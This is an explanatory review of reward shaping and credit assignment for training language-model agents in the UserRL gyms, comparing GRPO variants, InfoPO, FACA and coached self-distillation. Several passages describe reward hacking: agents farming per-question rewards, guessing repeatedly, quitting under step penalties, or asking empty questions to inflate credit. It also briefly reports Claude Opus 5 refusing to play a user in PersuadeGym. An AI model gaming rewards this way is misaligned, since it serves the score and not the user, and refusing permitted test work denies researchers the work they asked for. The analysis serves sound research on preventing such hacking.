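In IntentionGym, asking questions is the whole task, so shaping has no later result to distort. The agent is rewarded for each detail only once, which limits its total reward. FunctionGym, TelepathyGym and SearchGym have no shaping. One could add it safely to TelepathyGym by using the information gained so far, in bits, as the potential. The environment would need a list of possible entities to calculate this, and a language model would still have to answer the questions correctly.

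### What the final score catches

Kong and colleagues explain that the published evaluation score in TravelGym and TauGym depends on the agent's final decision, while in the other six gyms it is the sum of the turn rewards. Scoring the final decision is a safeguard, since an agent that asked a traveler 12 good questions and booked nothing would score zero in TravelGym. In PersuadeGym, an agent that gained 2/6 from a wavering user would raise its published score.

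The safeguard doesn't affect training, because the model's weight updates depend on the turn rewards. If those rewards favor endless questions, the model learns to ask them, and developers see the problem in the final score only afterward. They can then stop training or go back to an earlier version of the model, but they can't tell from the score which reward caused the problem.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer intended. A model scored each of the agent's replies to a simulated user, and the reward for a conversation was the average score. The reward rose throughout training, but performance on a separate test, MindEval, improved at first and then declined. One of the habits the researchers had to penalize was asking several questions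 in one reply. TravelGym limits that habit by rewarding at most one preference per message, and IntentionGym discourages it with a deduction.

Averaging scores across gyms also gives IntentionGym extra weight, because a perfect conversation there is usually worth more than 2, compared with 1 in most other gyms. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 1.74 in IntentionGym and at most 0.86 anywhere else. IntentionGym has only 4 percent of the test tasks but accounts for 24 percent of this model's average over all tasks. Kong and colleagues give every gym equal weight, as do Cai and colleagues. With the same scores, equal weighting would raise IntentionGym's share to 45 percent. Dividing each IntentionGym score by the maximum for its task would solve the problem.

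### Rewards for the result alone

The simplest protection against loopholes is to reward only completed tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) does this for agents that use tools and talk with simulated users, giving a reward of 1 if the agent fulfills the request under the rules it was given and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that this leaves the agent free to take any route to the right outcome and gives it no reward for well-formatted tool calls that accomplish nothing. It also warns that complicated rewards may discourage trial and error.

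The argument is convincing for customer service if the check is sound. It is weaker for the UserRL gyms that accept repeated answers, where reaching a correct result may take the user a lot of effort. Yao and colleagues measured how often agents were right with their first answer and how often they were right by the end of a conversation of up to 15 turns. Their training method, BAO, penalizes an agent for submitting two answers in a row.

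| Agent | FunctionGym, first answer | FunctionGym, any answer | TelepathyGym, first answer | TelepathyGym, any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UserRL | 24% | 53% | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with BAO | 27% | 69% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 42% | 80% | 85% |

More than half of the UserRL agent's successes in FunctionGym came after at least one wrong answer. The reward is 1 with or without earlier wrong answers, so the agent has no incentive to be sure before it answers. Wrong answers do no harm in FunctionGym because a program checks the number, but a customer would probably leave after having to reject three of them.

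### The price of a turn

Every UserRL gym has an optional step penalty, deducted for each turn. The default is zero, which Qian and colleagues kept in their experiments. They capped conversations at 16 turns, and three of their four training variants also favored early progress by discounting later rewards.

With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, a correct guess in TelepathyGym would be worth 0.80 on turn 4 but only 0.30 on turn 14, so the agent would have a reason to ask informative questions. In TravelGym, a question would earn 0.15 if it drew out a preference and lose 0.05 if it didn't. Counting only these immediate rewards, asking would be worthwhile if at least 25 percent of questions succeeded, which is slightly below GPT-4o's rate of 28 percent.

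The same penalty could teach an agent to give up. If a TelepathyGym puzzle takes all 16 turns and the agent has a probability p of solving it, playing on earns p − 0.80 on average, while ending the conversation after one turn earns −0.05. The agent does better by quitting unless p is above 0.75. It may be able to quit, because UserBench ends the conversation when a model fails to call the tool, although the setup used for testing forces a call on every turn. In TurtleGym, where even good models average about 0.3, a long game would usually lose more in penalties than it earned.

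Yao and colleagues added a penalty in the opposite direction because some models reasoned so long that they used up their allowance of text. If an agent fails after T′ of the T available turns, the penalty lowers the reward for every turn by an amount proportional to (T − T′)/T′. An agent that fails after 5 of 15 turns therefore loses four times as much per turn as one that fails after 10.

BAO's results suggest that a targeted penalty can work better than a penalty on every turn. Without BAO's two penalties, answers rose from 19 to 53 percent of the agent's actions in TelepathyGym, and the agent identified 23 entities instead of 27. In FunctionGym, answers rose from 21 to 38 percent, and the agent solved 56 tasks instead of 54. The penalties greatly reduced the share of answers with little or no loss of performance. However, the study counts only submitted answers as a burden on the user,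 although a real person playing TelepathyGym would have to reply to questions as well.

Qian and colleagues use two measures to compare thorough and quick agents. *Effective turns* is the number of turns before an agent earns its last reward. The trained Qwen3-8B had the highest average, 6.6, while the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 2.3. They treat a higher number as better because it means the agent can still make progress late in a conversation. But an agent also gets a higher number for identifying an entity on turn 15 than for identifying it on turn 5.

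The other measure, *time-weighted performance*, multiplies every turn reward by UserBench's weight of 1/(i + 1). This favors speed, but the measure also counts TravelGym's small rewards for questions and searches, so an agent can raise its score by searching for everything at the start, whether or not it books anything suitable later.

In the UserBench paper, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals conflict, because a user may welcome a few questions but tire of many. They suggest reducing the reward for late answers and penalizing correct answers that the agent gave without enough conversation to support them. The penalty would discourage lucky guesses, but "enough" is hard to define. In the recorded Travel-444 conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet found the best flight after hearing three of the user's four flight preferences. A rule that required all four would have made it ask an unnecessary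 question.

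## Training an agent on turn rewards

The gyms give rewards for each turn, but a language model is trained on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the agent wrote, the training method has to determine whether to make it more or less likely in future, and by how much. UserRL uses a modified version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for this. Qian and colleagues tested four ways of feeding the gyms' rewards into it.

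### How GRPO works

A score of 0.6 would be excellent on a hard TurtleGym puzzle but mediocre on an easy travel task, so a training method needs an expected score to compare against. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second model to predict it. According to *TSR* (2026), this second model can take a lot of compute to train, and its training can be unstable. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the average score instead.

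One round of training on a task goes like this:

1. The agent makes several attempts, eight in UserRL. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Each attempt gets a single score R, the trajectory score.
3. The program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the group's scores.
4. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, A = (R − μ) / (σ + η), where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
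5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1, so rare successes have the strongest effect. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes.

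GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the token's advantage. The clip function limits ρ to within a small distance ε of 1. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it still more likely doesn't increase the objective. Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Qian and colleagues removed that penalty to encourage exploration and help the model adapt to the new tool.

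In its original form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. *Odysseus* (2026) trains models on games of more than 100 turns. It describes the usual extension of GRPO to long tasks, which adds up all the rewards and gives every turn credit for the total. A pointless question in a successful conversation then gets as much credit as the question that revealed the user's main preference. Pointless questions also occur in failed conversations, so the errors tend to cancel out, but this can take a lot of training.

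### Scoring a whole conversation

UserRL offers two trajectory scores. If r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the turn rewards, they are:

- **Sum:** r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T
- **Reward-to-go:** r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

The discount factor γ is 0.8 in the experiments, so a reward loses a fifth of its value with every turn of delay. Suppose a traveler needs a single booking, and three agents handle it differently:

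| What the agent does | Turn rewards | Sum | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a good question, asks a vague one, searches, books the best option | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.128 + 0.512 = 0.84 |
| Searches and guesses right | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Searches and guesses wrong | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent that asks questions beats even a lucky guesser when rewards are summed, but loses to one under reward-to-go. However, an agent can't control whether its guess is lucky. If a guess finds the best option with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, guessing is worth 0.2 + 0.8p on average. Assuming that asking always leads to the best option and the agent gets one attempt, guessing exceeds the 0.84 from asking only if p is above 0.8. Choosing at random among TravelGym's 13 plausible options gives a p far below that.

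Guessing can outscore the careful agent in this example only because that agent asks a vague question. Without it, the careful agent would score 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 1.0, the same as a guess that is always right. The total is 1.0 for any number of good questions before a single perfect booking, because delaying a reward of 1.0 by one turn lowers its value by 0.2, and a good question earns 0.2. A wasted question lowers the total because it doesn't make up for the delay.

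However, trips have at least two bookings, and a question delays every later booking. Three perfect bookings in a row are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. If the agent asks a good question first, the total falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 2.44 = 2.15. An agent that already books well therefore benefits from a question only if the answer improves its bookings. An agent that expects to earn less than 1.0 from the rest of the conversation benefits from any rewarded question, even if it ignores the reply.

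Here is how the advantages would look if the agent made four attempts at the single booking and guessed in three of them:

| Attempt | Advantage with sum | Advantage with reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions, books the best option | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Guesses right | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Guesses wrong | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Guesses wrong | −0.99 | −0.99 |

With reward-to-go, the lucky guess gets the largest advantage, but the two wrong guesses outweigh it. Overall, training still discourages guessing and encourages asking.

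Reward-to-go can also help the agent learn when all its attempts have the same summed reward. If all eight attempts at a FunctionGym task succeed, each sum is 1, so every advantage calculated from the sums is zero. With reward-to-go, solving the task on turn 5 is worth 0.41 and solving it on turn 15 only 0.04, so the agent still learns to prefer the faster attempts.

### Dividing the credit among turns

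UserRL also gives each turn its own signal, which all the tokens in the turn share. There are four ways to calculate it from the reward r for the turn:

- **Naive:** the signal is r itself.
- **Equalized:** every turn has the same constant signal.
- **Reward-to-go:** the signal is r plus all later rewards, discounted by γ for each turn of delay.
- **Exponential mapping:** the signal is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − e⁻ᵏʳ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ), with k = 2 in the experiments. This turns a reward between 0 and 1 into a signal between 0.5 and 1, and raises small rewards more than large ones.

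For the conversation with the vague question, the signals are as follows, taking 1 as the constant:

| Turn | Naive | Equalized | Reward-to-go | Exponential mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good question | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Vague question | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Search | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Best booking | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these measures how much a turn helped. Reward-to-go gives the vague question almost as much as the good one, because both came before the booking. Exponential mapping separates those two, but it gives 0.5 to every turn without a reward, so in FunctionGym a trial that reveals the rule would get the same signal as one that reveals nothing. Qian and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and suggest that better signals may have to be specific to each environment.

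### A formula that can't be right as printed

The UserRL paper combines the two choices in one formula. The advantage of each token is (s − μ) / (σ + η), where s is the signal for the token's turn, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's trajectory scores.

This can't work if "equalized" means a fixed constant. In the group of four attempts above, scored with reward-to-go, μ is 0.56 and σ is 0.36. With a constant of 1, every token in all four attempts would have an advantage of 1.21. Training would reinforce the wrong guesses as much as the careful conversation, so the agent could not learn which was better. Yet the equalized signal produced the best results in the paper, so the experiments must have used something other than a fixed constant.

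One way to repair the formula is to replace the constant with each attempt's own trajectory score. Another is to multiply the attempt's advantage by the signal, which gives s × (R − μ) / (σ + η). With the equalized signal, both are equivalent to ordinary GRPO.

The rest of the paper fits multiplication better. It describes the turn rewards as "scaled and integrated" into the final advantages. It also says that the naive signal gives zero advantage to turns without a reward, which would follow from multiplying by zero but not from subtracting μ from zero.

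UserRL is built on the training framework verl, which lets users add their own ways of computing advantages. Qian and colleagues select one called `grpo_multiturn`. Their documentation lists the options for signals and scores but doesn't give the formula, so it doesn't settle the question. Its example configuration pairs the equalized signal with the sum, the weakest of the four combinations in the paper, so anyone who wants the best published setting has to change it.

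Other researchers have interpreted the method differently. Yao and colleagues subtract the group's average total reward from each turn's reward-to-go, which is close to the printed formula. Kong and colleagues describe the equalized signal as rewards normalized by length. The uncertainty mainly affects the results for the reward-to-go and exponential signals, because their effects depend on the formula. The comparison between the two trajectory scores is more reliable, because both repairs give the same method when the signal is equalized.

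### Why the naive signal failed

Qian and colleagues left the naive signal out of their main experiments because it quickly made training collapse. They explain that most turns receive no reward, even though some of them are essential, such as the questions in TelepathyGym.

The same problem arises in FunctionGym and TurtleGym, which the agents did train on. If the signal multiplies the advantage in FunctionGym, a correct answer gets all the credit, even though earlier trials made it possible. The agent then learns to submit answers but not to investigate first.

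Failed attempts cause even more trouble. In the group of four, an attempt that searched and guessed wrong has an advantage of −0.99. Multiplying this by the naive signals, 0.2 for the search and 0 for the wrong guess, gives −0.20 and 0. Training would therefore discourage the useful search without penalizing the wrong guess.

A good question earns 0.2, below the group's average score of 0.56, so the printed formula would give it an advantage of −0.99 even in the successful conversation. Under either formula, the agent would learn not to look for information.

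### How the experiments ran

The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues first gave them a *cold start*, a short round of supervised training on good examples. To get the examples, they had GPT-4o play both the agent and the user in the five training gyms, then ranked the conversations and kept the best from each gym. The appendix gives a total of 1,000 kept conversations, which fits the numbers Yao and colleagues report for two of the gyms, 199 for TurtleGym and 92 for FunctionGym. The main text seems to give 1,000 for every gym, but the largest gym has only 925 training tasks.

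The five gyms have 2,686 training tasks, so about 1,700 remained for reinforcement learning. Training went through them 15 times, with eight attempts at each task and at most 16 turns per attempt. One step covered 128 tasks, or 1,024 conversations. Qian and colleagues estimate four million calls to the simulated user, based on 2,000 tasks (rounded up) × 15 passes × 8 attempts × 16 turns. This is an upper limit, because conversations can end early and FunctionGym doesn't use a language model.

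To keep the cost down, the group used the open model Qwen3-32B to simulate the user during training. They used GPT-4o for this in the tests. Each run took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H200 processors. They set aside 5 percent of the data for validation and used it to choose the best saved version of each model.

### Results of the four combinations

The table gives each model's average score over all 1,010 test tasks, its effective turns (the number of turns before its last reward), and its time-weighted performance.

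| Model | Turn signal | Trajectory score | Average score | Effective turns | Time-weighted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Equalized | Reward-to-go | 0.565 | 6.6 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.554 | 5.1 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exponential | Reward-to-go | 0.534 | 5.9 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-8B | Equalized | Sum | 0.508 | 6.2 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B | Equalized | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 6.1 | 0.642 |
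| Qwen3-4B | Exponential | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 5.7 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 5.7 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-4B | Equalized | Sum | 0.466 | 5.4 | 0.512 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 0.470 | 5.8 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 0.445 | 3.4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | – | – | 0.313 | 2.8 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | – | – | 0.293 | 2.3 | 0.267 |

Switching the trajectory score from the sum to reward-to-go raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. With reward-to-go, the choice of turn signal made a difference of at most 0.04, and the second-best signal differed between the two models. Qian and colleagues conclude that how one scores the whole conversation matters more than how one divides credit among turns.

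That conclusion is reasonable for these signals, but it rests on only one score for each combination. It also doesn't mean that dividing credit is unimportant, since none of the signals identifies which turns helped. The experiments used only one discount factor, 0.8, so they don't show whether it is a good choice.

The untrained Qwen models typically earned their last reward on turn 2 or 3, and the trained ones on turn 5 or 6. The 8B model had slightly more effective turns with discounted reward-to-go than with the sum, so discounting didn't stop it from using its turns. All the models trained with reward-to-go also had better time-weighted scores, which is unsurprising because reward-to-go and the time-weighted score both favor early rewards.

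Kong and colleagues, who trained without a cold start, found that the UserRL method shortened conversations from the start of training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher number of effective turns, since training may cut turns that earn nothing while the agent keeps earning rewards later on. Models may also learn to hold longer conversations from GPT-4o's examples, while reinforcement learning alone may lead to shorter ones.

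### What the average favors

On their project page, Qian and colleagues report that the best model's average is 20 percent higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That average is weighted by the number of test tasks, so TravelGym counts for nearly half of it. TravelGym is also where training helped most relative to the closed models.

Without TravelGym, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead the best 8B model by 0.578 to 0.558. With all gyms weighted equally, the 8B model would still lead, but only by 0.645 to 0.634. The claim that small trained models beat the closed models of 2025 therefore depends heavily on one gym. The advantage of reward-to-go over the sum is more robust. Under equal weights, every combination that scores trajectories with reward-to-go still beats the sum, for both model sizes.

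A second problem is that the average mixes gyms the models trained on with held-out gyms. The scores below separate the two, again weighting every task equally. Held-out averages can exceed 1 because IntentionGym scores can.

| Model | Five training gyms | Three held-out gyms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.123 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3-4B, equalized with sum | 0.344 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-4B, equalized with reward-to-go | 0.407 | 0.997 |
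| Qwen3-8B, equalized with reward-to-go | 0.453 | 1.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.321 | 1.051 |
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 1.072 |

The best training more than tripled the 4B model's score in the training gyms, but raised its score in the held-out gyms by only 4 percent. Two of the four combinations, including the one with the sum, slightly lowered the held-out score. Both closed models still scored higher than every trained model in the held-out gyms.

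The 4B model had little room to improve in SearchGym but plenty in TelepathyGym and IntentionGym. Phan and colleagues later found that Qwen3-8B improved in TelepathyGym, which suggests that some skills carry over. In the original experiments, though, nearly all the measured improvement was in the kinds of task the models had practiced.

The paper also gives no score for Qwen3-8B before training, so readers can't calculate how much the model improved. Yao and colleagues tested the untrained model in three of the gyms. It did worse than the trained version in all three, most clearly in FunctionGym, where it solved 4 of 78 tasks and the trained version solved 33.

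### What the cold start contributed

Qian and colleagues also trained both models without the cold start, using the equalized signal and reward-to-go. These models started lower and stopped improving early, while models with a cold start kept improving and scored more than twice as high in some gyms. They found the same pattern with the exponential signal and called the cold start critical.

A cold start on good examples probably helps because GRPO learns by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. A model that can't use the tool fails all eight attempts, so the scores are identical and it learns nothing from them. Kong and colleagues found that without a cold start, 42 percent of Qwen3-4B's groups of attempts had identical outcomes early in training. Good examples teach the model enough to succeed on some attempts, so the scores differ.

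Still, "critical" is probably too strong a word for the cold start, since reinforcement learning can clearly work without it. Kong and colleagues trained the same 4B model with the same combination of signal and score but no cold start, and its average score, weighted by test size, rose from 0.295 to 0.470. With a cold start, the model trained by Qian and colleagues went from 0.293 to 0.527. The gap of 0.057 between the final scores is only a rough estimate of what the cold start adds, because the setups also differ in other ways, including the simulated user and the number of attempts per task. The cold start seems to matter most where a model has to learn an unfamiliar procedure, since the largest relative gaps between the two sets of results are in TauGym and FunctionGym.

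The trained 8B model learned from GPT-4o's best conversations in a cold start as well as from reinforcement learning, but the project page attributes its lead over the untrained 32B model "solely" to reinforcement learning. The main results don't include a model that had only the cold start, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from imitation and how much from the rewards.

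## Later methods for crediting single turns

In TurtleGym, questions earn no reward, whether they uncover the key to the story or are pointless. UserRL's best method gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so if both kinds of question come up in one conversation, training reinforces or discourages them equally. Three methods from 2026 are designed to distinguish them. InfoPO checks whether the user's reply changed what the agent did next, while FACA and Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation use the user's reaction. All three also give the agent something to learn from when every attempt at a task gets the same score.

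### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. If an agent solves a task with probability p, all G attempts succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. Both very hard and very easy tasks therefore waste most of their attempts:

| Chance of solving the task | Identical scores, 5 attempts | Identical scores, 8 attempts |
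|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 66% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |

Kong and colleagues measured how often this happens early in training, with five attempts per task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were identical in 38 percent of groups in the UserRL gyms, 31 percent in ColBench and 76 percent in τ²-Bench. The untrained model solves about 12 percent of τ²-Bench tasks. If it had that chance on every task, only about half of the groups would have identical scores. The actual share is higher, probably because there are many tasks that the model never solves.

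One remedy is to replace these groups with attempts at new tasks. The training method DAPO does this, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it does so only after the agent has finished all the attempts in a group. In the UserRL gyms, the simulated user would already have written its replies by then. With this remedy, the agent also learns nothing about tasks it always fails.

According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), another method, RL-ZVP, keeps the groups and bases credit on how uncertain the model was about each token. This gives the agent a training signal, but one that doesn't depend on whether a question helped.

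The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also covers methods that score every turn with a separate model, such as SWEET-RL's critic or TARL's language-model judge. InfoPO does not need a critic or a judge.

### InfoPO: whether the reply changed the next action

InfoPO, which Kong and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, gives a question credit in three steps:

1. The agent asks the question, receives a reply and takes its next action as usual.
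2. The program replaces the reply with the words "No information found." and calculates how likely the agent would then have been to take the same action.
3. The question gets credit for the difference.

If the next action consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, and h is the conversation up to and including the question, the credit is

(1/L) × Σ [log p(yₖ | h, reply) − log p(yₖ | h, placeholder)]

where each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the action. Suppose the agent asks a traveler about airlines, learns that they like United, and then books flight F15. With made-up probabilities and an action of only three tokens, the calculation looks like this:

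| Token | Probability with the reply | Probability with the placeholder | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| flight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| F15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |

The question's reward is the average, 1.00. If the traveler had no preference, the two columns would probably be almost the same and the reward would be close to zero. CIGAsk makes a similar comparison but uses the probability of the correct answer, which must be supplied in advance. InfoPO needs only the action the agent took.

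The program then standardizes the credits, subtracting the average over all turns in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. It adds the result, A_info, to the usual advantage from the outcome:

A = A_outcome + β × g × A_info, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

Here s is the standard deviation of the group's outcome scores, and β and T are constants. The factor g is a *gate* that gives the information signal more weight when the outcome scores vary less. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when all scores are identical. In that case, with β = 0.5, the value used for the UserRL gyms, a turn whose credit is one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of 0.25.

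How far the gate closes depends on T. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds and the scores are 0 or 1, so s is 0.4. In τ²-Bench, where T is 0.05, the gate falls to 0.0003, which switches the information signal off. In the UserRL gyms, where T is 0.5, the gate falls only to 0.31, so the agent still gets substantial credit for information when outcomes differ.

### What the theorems establish

Kong and colleagues prove that a question's average credit equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. However, the proof uses the agent's average behavior over all the replies the user might have given as its baseline, while the method uses the agent's behavior after a placeholder. The proof also omits the method's division by L.

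Using "No information found." as the placeholder can give credit to a question that yields no information. If a user answers every question with "Please be more specific", the reply is completely predictable and the mutual information is zero. But the agent will probably react differently to that reply than to the placeholder, so the question can still earn credit.

The TelepathyGym example disproved the second theorem, which sets a minimum total credit for reliable success. The theorem's proof first reaches a correct bound that counts what all the replies so far reveal about the next action, but then drops the part that comes from earlier replies.

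This gap could matter in training. Suppose an agent in FunctionGym plans three trials, fetches the test case and then answers. The trials reveal the rule, but none changes the step right after it. InfoPO would give most of the credit to fetching the test case, which directly affects the answer. The trials could still get credit from the outcome, but only if the attempts in the group have different scores.

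### InfoPO's results and the test for empty questions

The table gives averages over 13 scores: the eight gyms, two measures from ColBench and three domains of τ²-Bench.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| UserRL's method | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without standardized credits | 0.400 | 0.443 |
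| InfoPO without outcome rewards | 0.312 | 0.319 |

InfoPO beat UserRL's method on all 13 scores with both models. When Qwen3-4B got credit only for information and none for outcomes, it ended up slightly worse than before training. Without the gate, Qwen2.5-7B did little better than with UserRL's method. If the version without the gate used the full β as its fixed weight, it also gave information at least twice as much weight as the gated version did, so the gate may have helped partly by reducing that weight.

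An agent could exploit InfoPO by asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply can change the agent's next action a lot. To check for this, Kong and colleagues compared broad questions with targeted ones, which ask for a specific detail such as an order number.

| | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit for targeted questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average credit for open questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
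| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns by credit | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Open questions among the top tenth | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The full method passes the test. But the gate isn't used to calculate a question's credit, so the difference must come from how the two agents learned to behave. The credit formula can reward empty questions, and the agent avoids them only when outcomes have enough influence.

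Kong and colleagues also tried three other placeholders, including random tokens, and the average credit stayed between 0.19 and 0.22. They compared only the credits, not agents trained on them. *IG-Search* (2026), which trains search agents with a similar comparison, found that the choice can affect the trained agents' scores. Its agents averaged 0.430 when the comparison replaced the retrieved documents with random ones, but 0.403 when it removed them. The paper attributes the lower score to the difference in length.

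### FACA: how the user reacted

In customer service, the customer's next message often shows whether the agent is making progress. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method that uses these messages to assign credit. It divides a conversation into segments, each containing everything the agent does between two customer messages, such as looking up an order, checking a price and proposing an exchange.

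Along with each message, the simulated customer writes a private label for its reaction, which the agent never sees. A fixed table converts the label into credit for the segment just before it:

| Customer's reaction | Credit |
|---|---|
| Agrees, gives a requested detail, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Is vague, or the label is unreadable | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a proposal, or changes their mind | −1 |

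The program standardizes these credits across attempts, comparing segments in the same position. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and the third segment earns +1 in six of them and −1 in two. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the standardized credits are 0.58 and −1.73. FACA multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the advantage from the outcome. Even if all eight attempts fail, the third segment gets 0.29 or −0.87. The comparison is approximate, because the third segment may be an identity check in one attempt and a refund in another.

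Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models only on airline and retail tasks, then tested them on nine task sets from Tau-Bench and its successors, including two task sets on telecom. The control models received the same training, but with credit for outcomes alone. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Success rate | 8B, control | 8B, FACA | 14B, control | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
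| All nine sets | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| The two telecom sets | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| The other seven sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

For the larger model, almost all of the gain comes from telecom. Zhao and colleagues suggest that customers' reactions are especially informative there because customers carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. In an airline task, the customer may not be able to tell whether the agent changed the right reservation.

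Some of the gain on τ²-Bench telecom may come from how the agents handled one kind of error. They sometimes tried to run tools that only the customer had, and a conversation ended after too many errors. In one pair of 14B runs, the FACA agent solved 73 telecom tasks that the control did not, and the control hit the error limit on 68 of them. The FACA agent made such errors too, but in the published example it recovered and handed the steps back to the customer.

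A set of single 8B runs shows that the reactions themselves matter and that varying credit from turn to turn is not enough. FACA averaged 39.4 percent and the control 34.7 percent. Assigning each reaction to a neighboring segment lowered FACA's average to 33.9 percent, randomizing whether reactions counted as good or bad lowered it to 32.7 percent, and reversing good and bad reactions lowered it to 15.1 percent.

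*EIBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations about emotions. After every reply, its simulated user updates a record of its feelings and its relationship with the agent, and the changes serve as the reward for that turn.

### Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation: notes in hindsight

A label of +1 or −1 can't tell the agent what was wrong with a message. In Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation (CSD), which Phan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, the feedback is in words. Their simulated user, MIMESIS, writes a private thought before each message, and training uses it as follows:

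1. A coaching model reads the conversation so far, the agent's message, and the user's thought and reply. It writes a short note on how the agent could have done better.
2. A copy of the agent reads the note and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the original message.
3. Training reinforces each token with a weight that depends on how the note changed its probability.

If the note multiplies a token's probability by r, the weight is r⁵ / (1 + r⁵). For a token that had a probability of 0.2, this gives:

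| Probability after reading the note | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |

CSD adds this to ordinary GRPO at a strength of 0.01. It works even when every attempt gets the same score, because the weights don't depend on the outcome. But the weights are never negative, so CSD doesn't directly discourage anything the agent wrote.

CSD also can't directly teach the agent to write what the note suggests. In one PersuadeGym example, the agent has to argue against mandatory climate disclosure but keeps repeating arguments for it. The note suggests asking whether transparency requires a law. CSD can give the repeated arguments less weight, but it reinforces that question only if the agent asks it in some attempt.

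Phan and colleagues prove that adding CSD to a GRPO step helps if the step is small and the weights track the true value of each token closely enough. Experiments are needed to tell whether the coaching notes are good enough to meet the second condition.

### The same gyms, with and without the new credit

To test CSD, Phan and colleagues compared it with InfoPO and with plain GRPO using reward-to-go, training Qwen3-8B with MIMESIS as the user in each case. The table averages each agent's scores over the nine simulated users in their tests, leaving out Claude Opus 5 in PersuadeGym, where it refused to play the user.

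| Gym | GRPO | InfoPO | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.174 |
| TurtleGym | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.313 |
| FunctionGym | 0.205 | 0.077 | 0.170 |
| TauGym | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| PersuadeGym | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.450 |
| IntentionGym | 1.929 | 1.763 | 1.850 |
| TelepathyGym | 0.575 | 0.556 | 0.618 |
| SearchGym | 0.494 | 0.442 | 0.515 |

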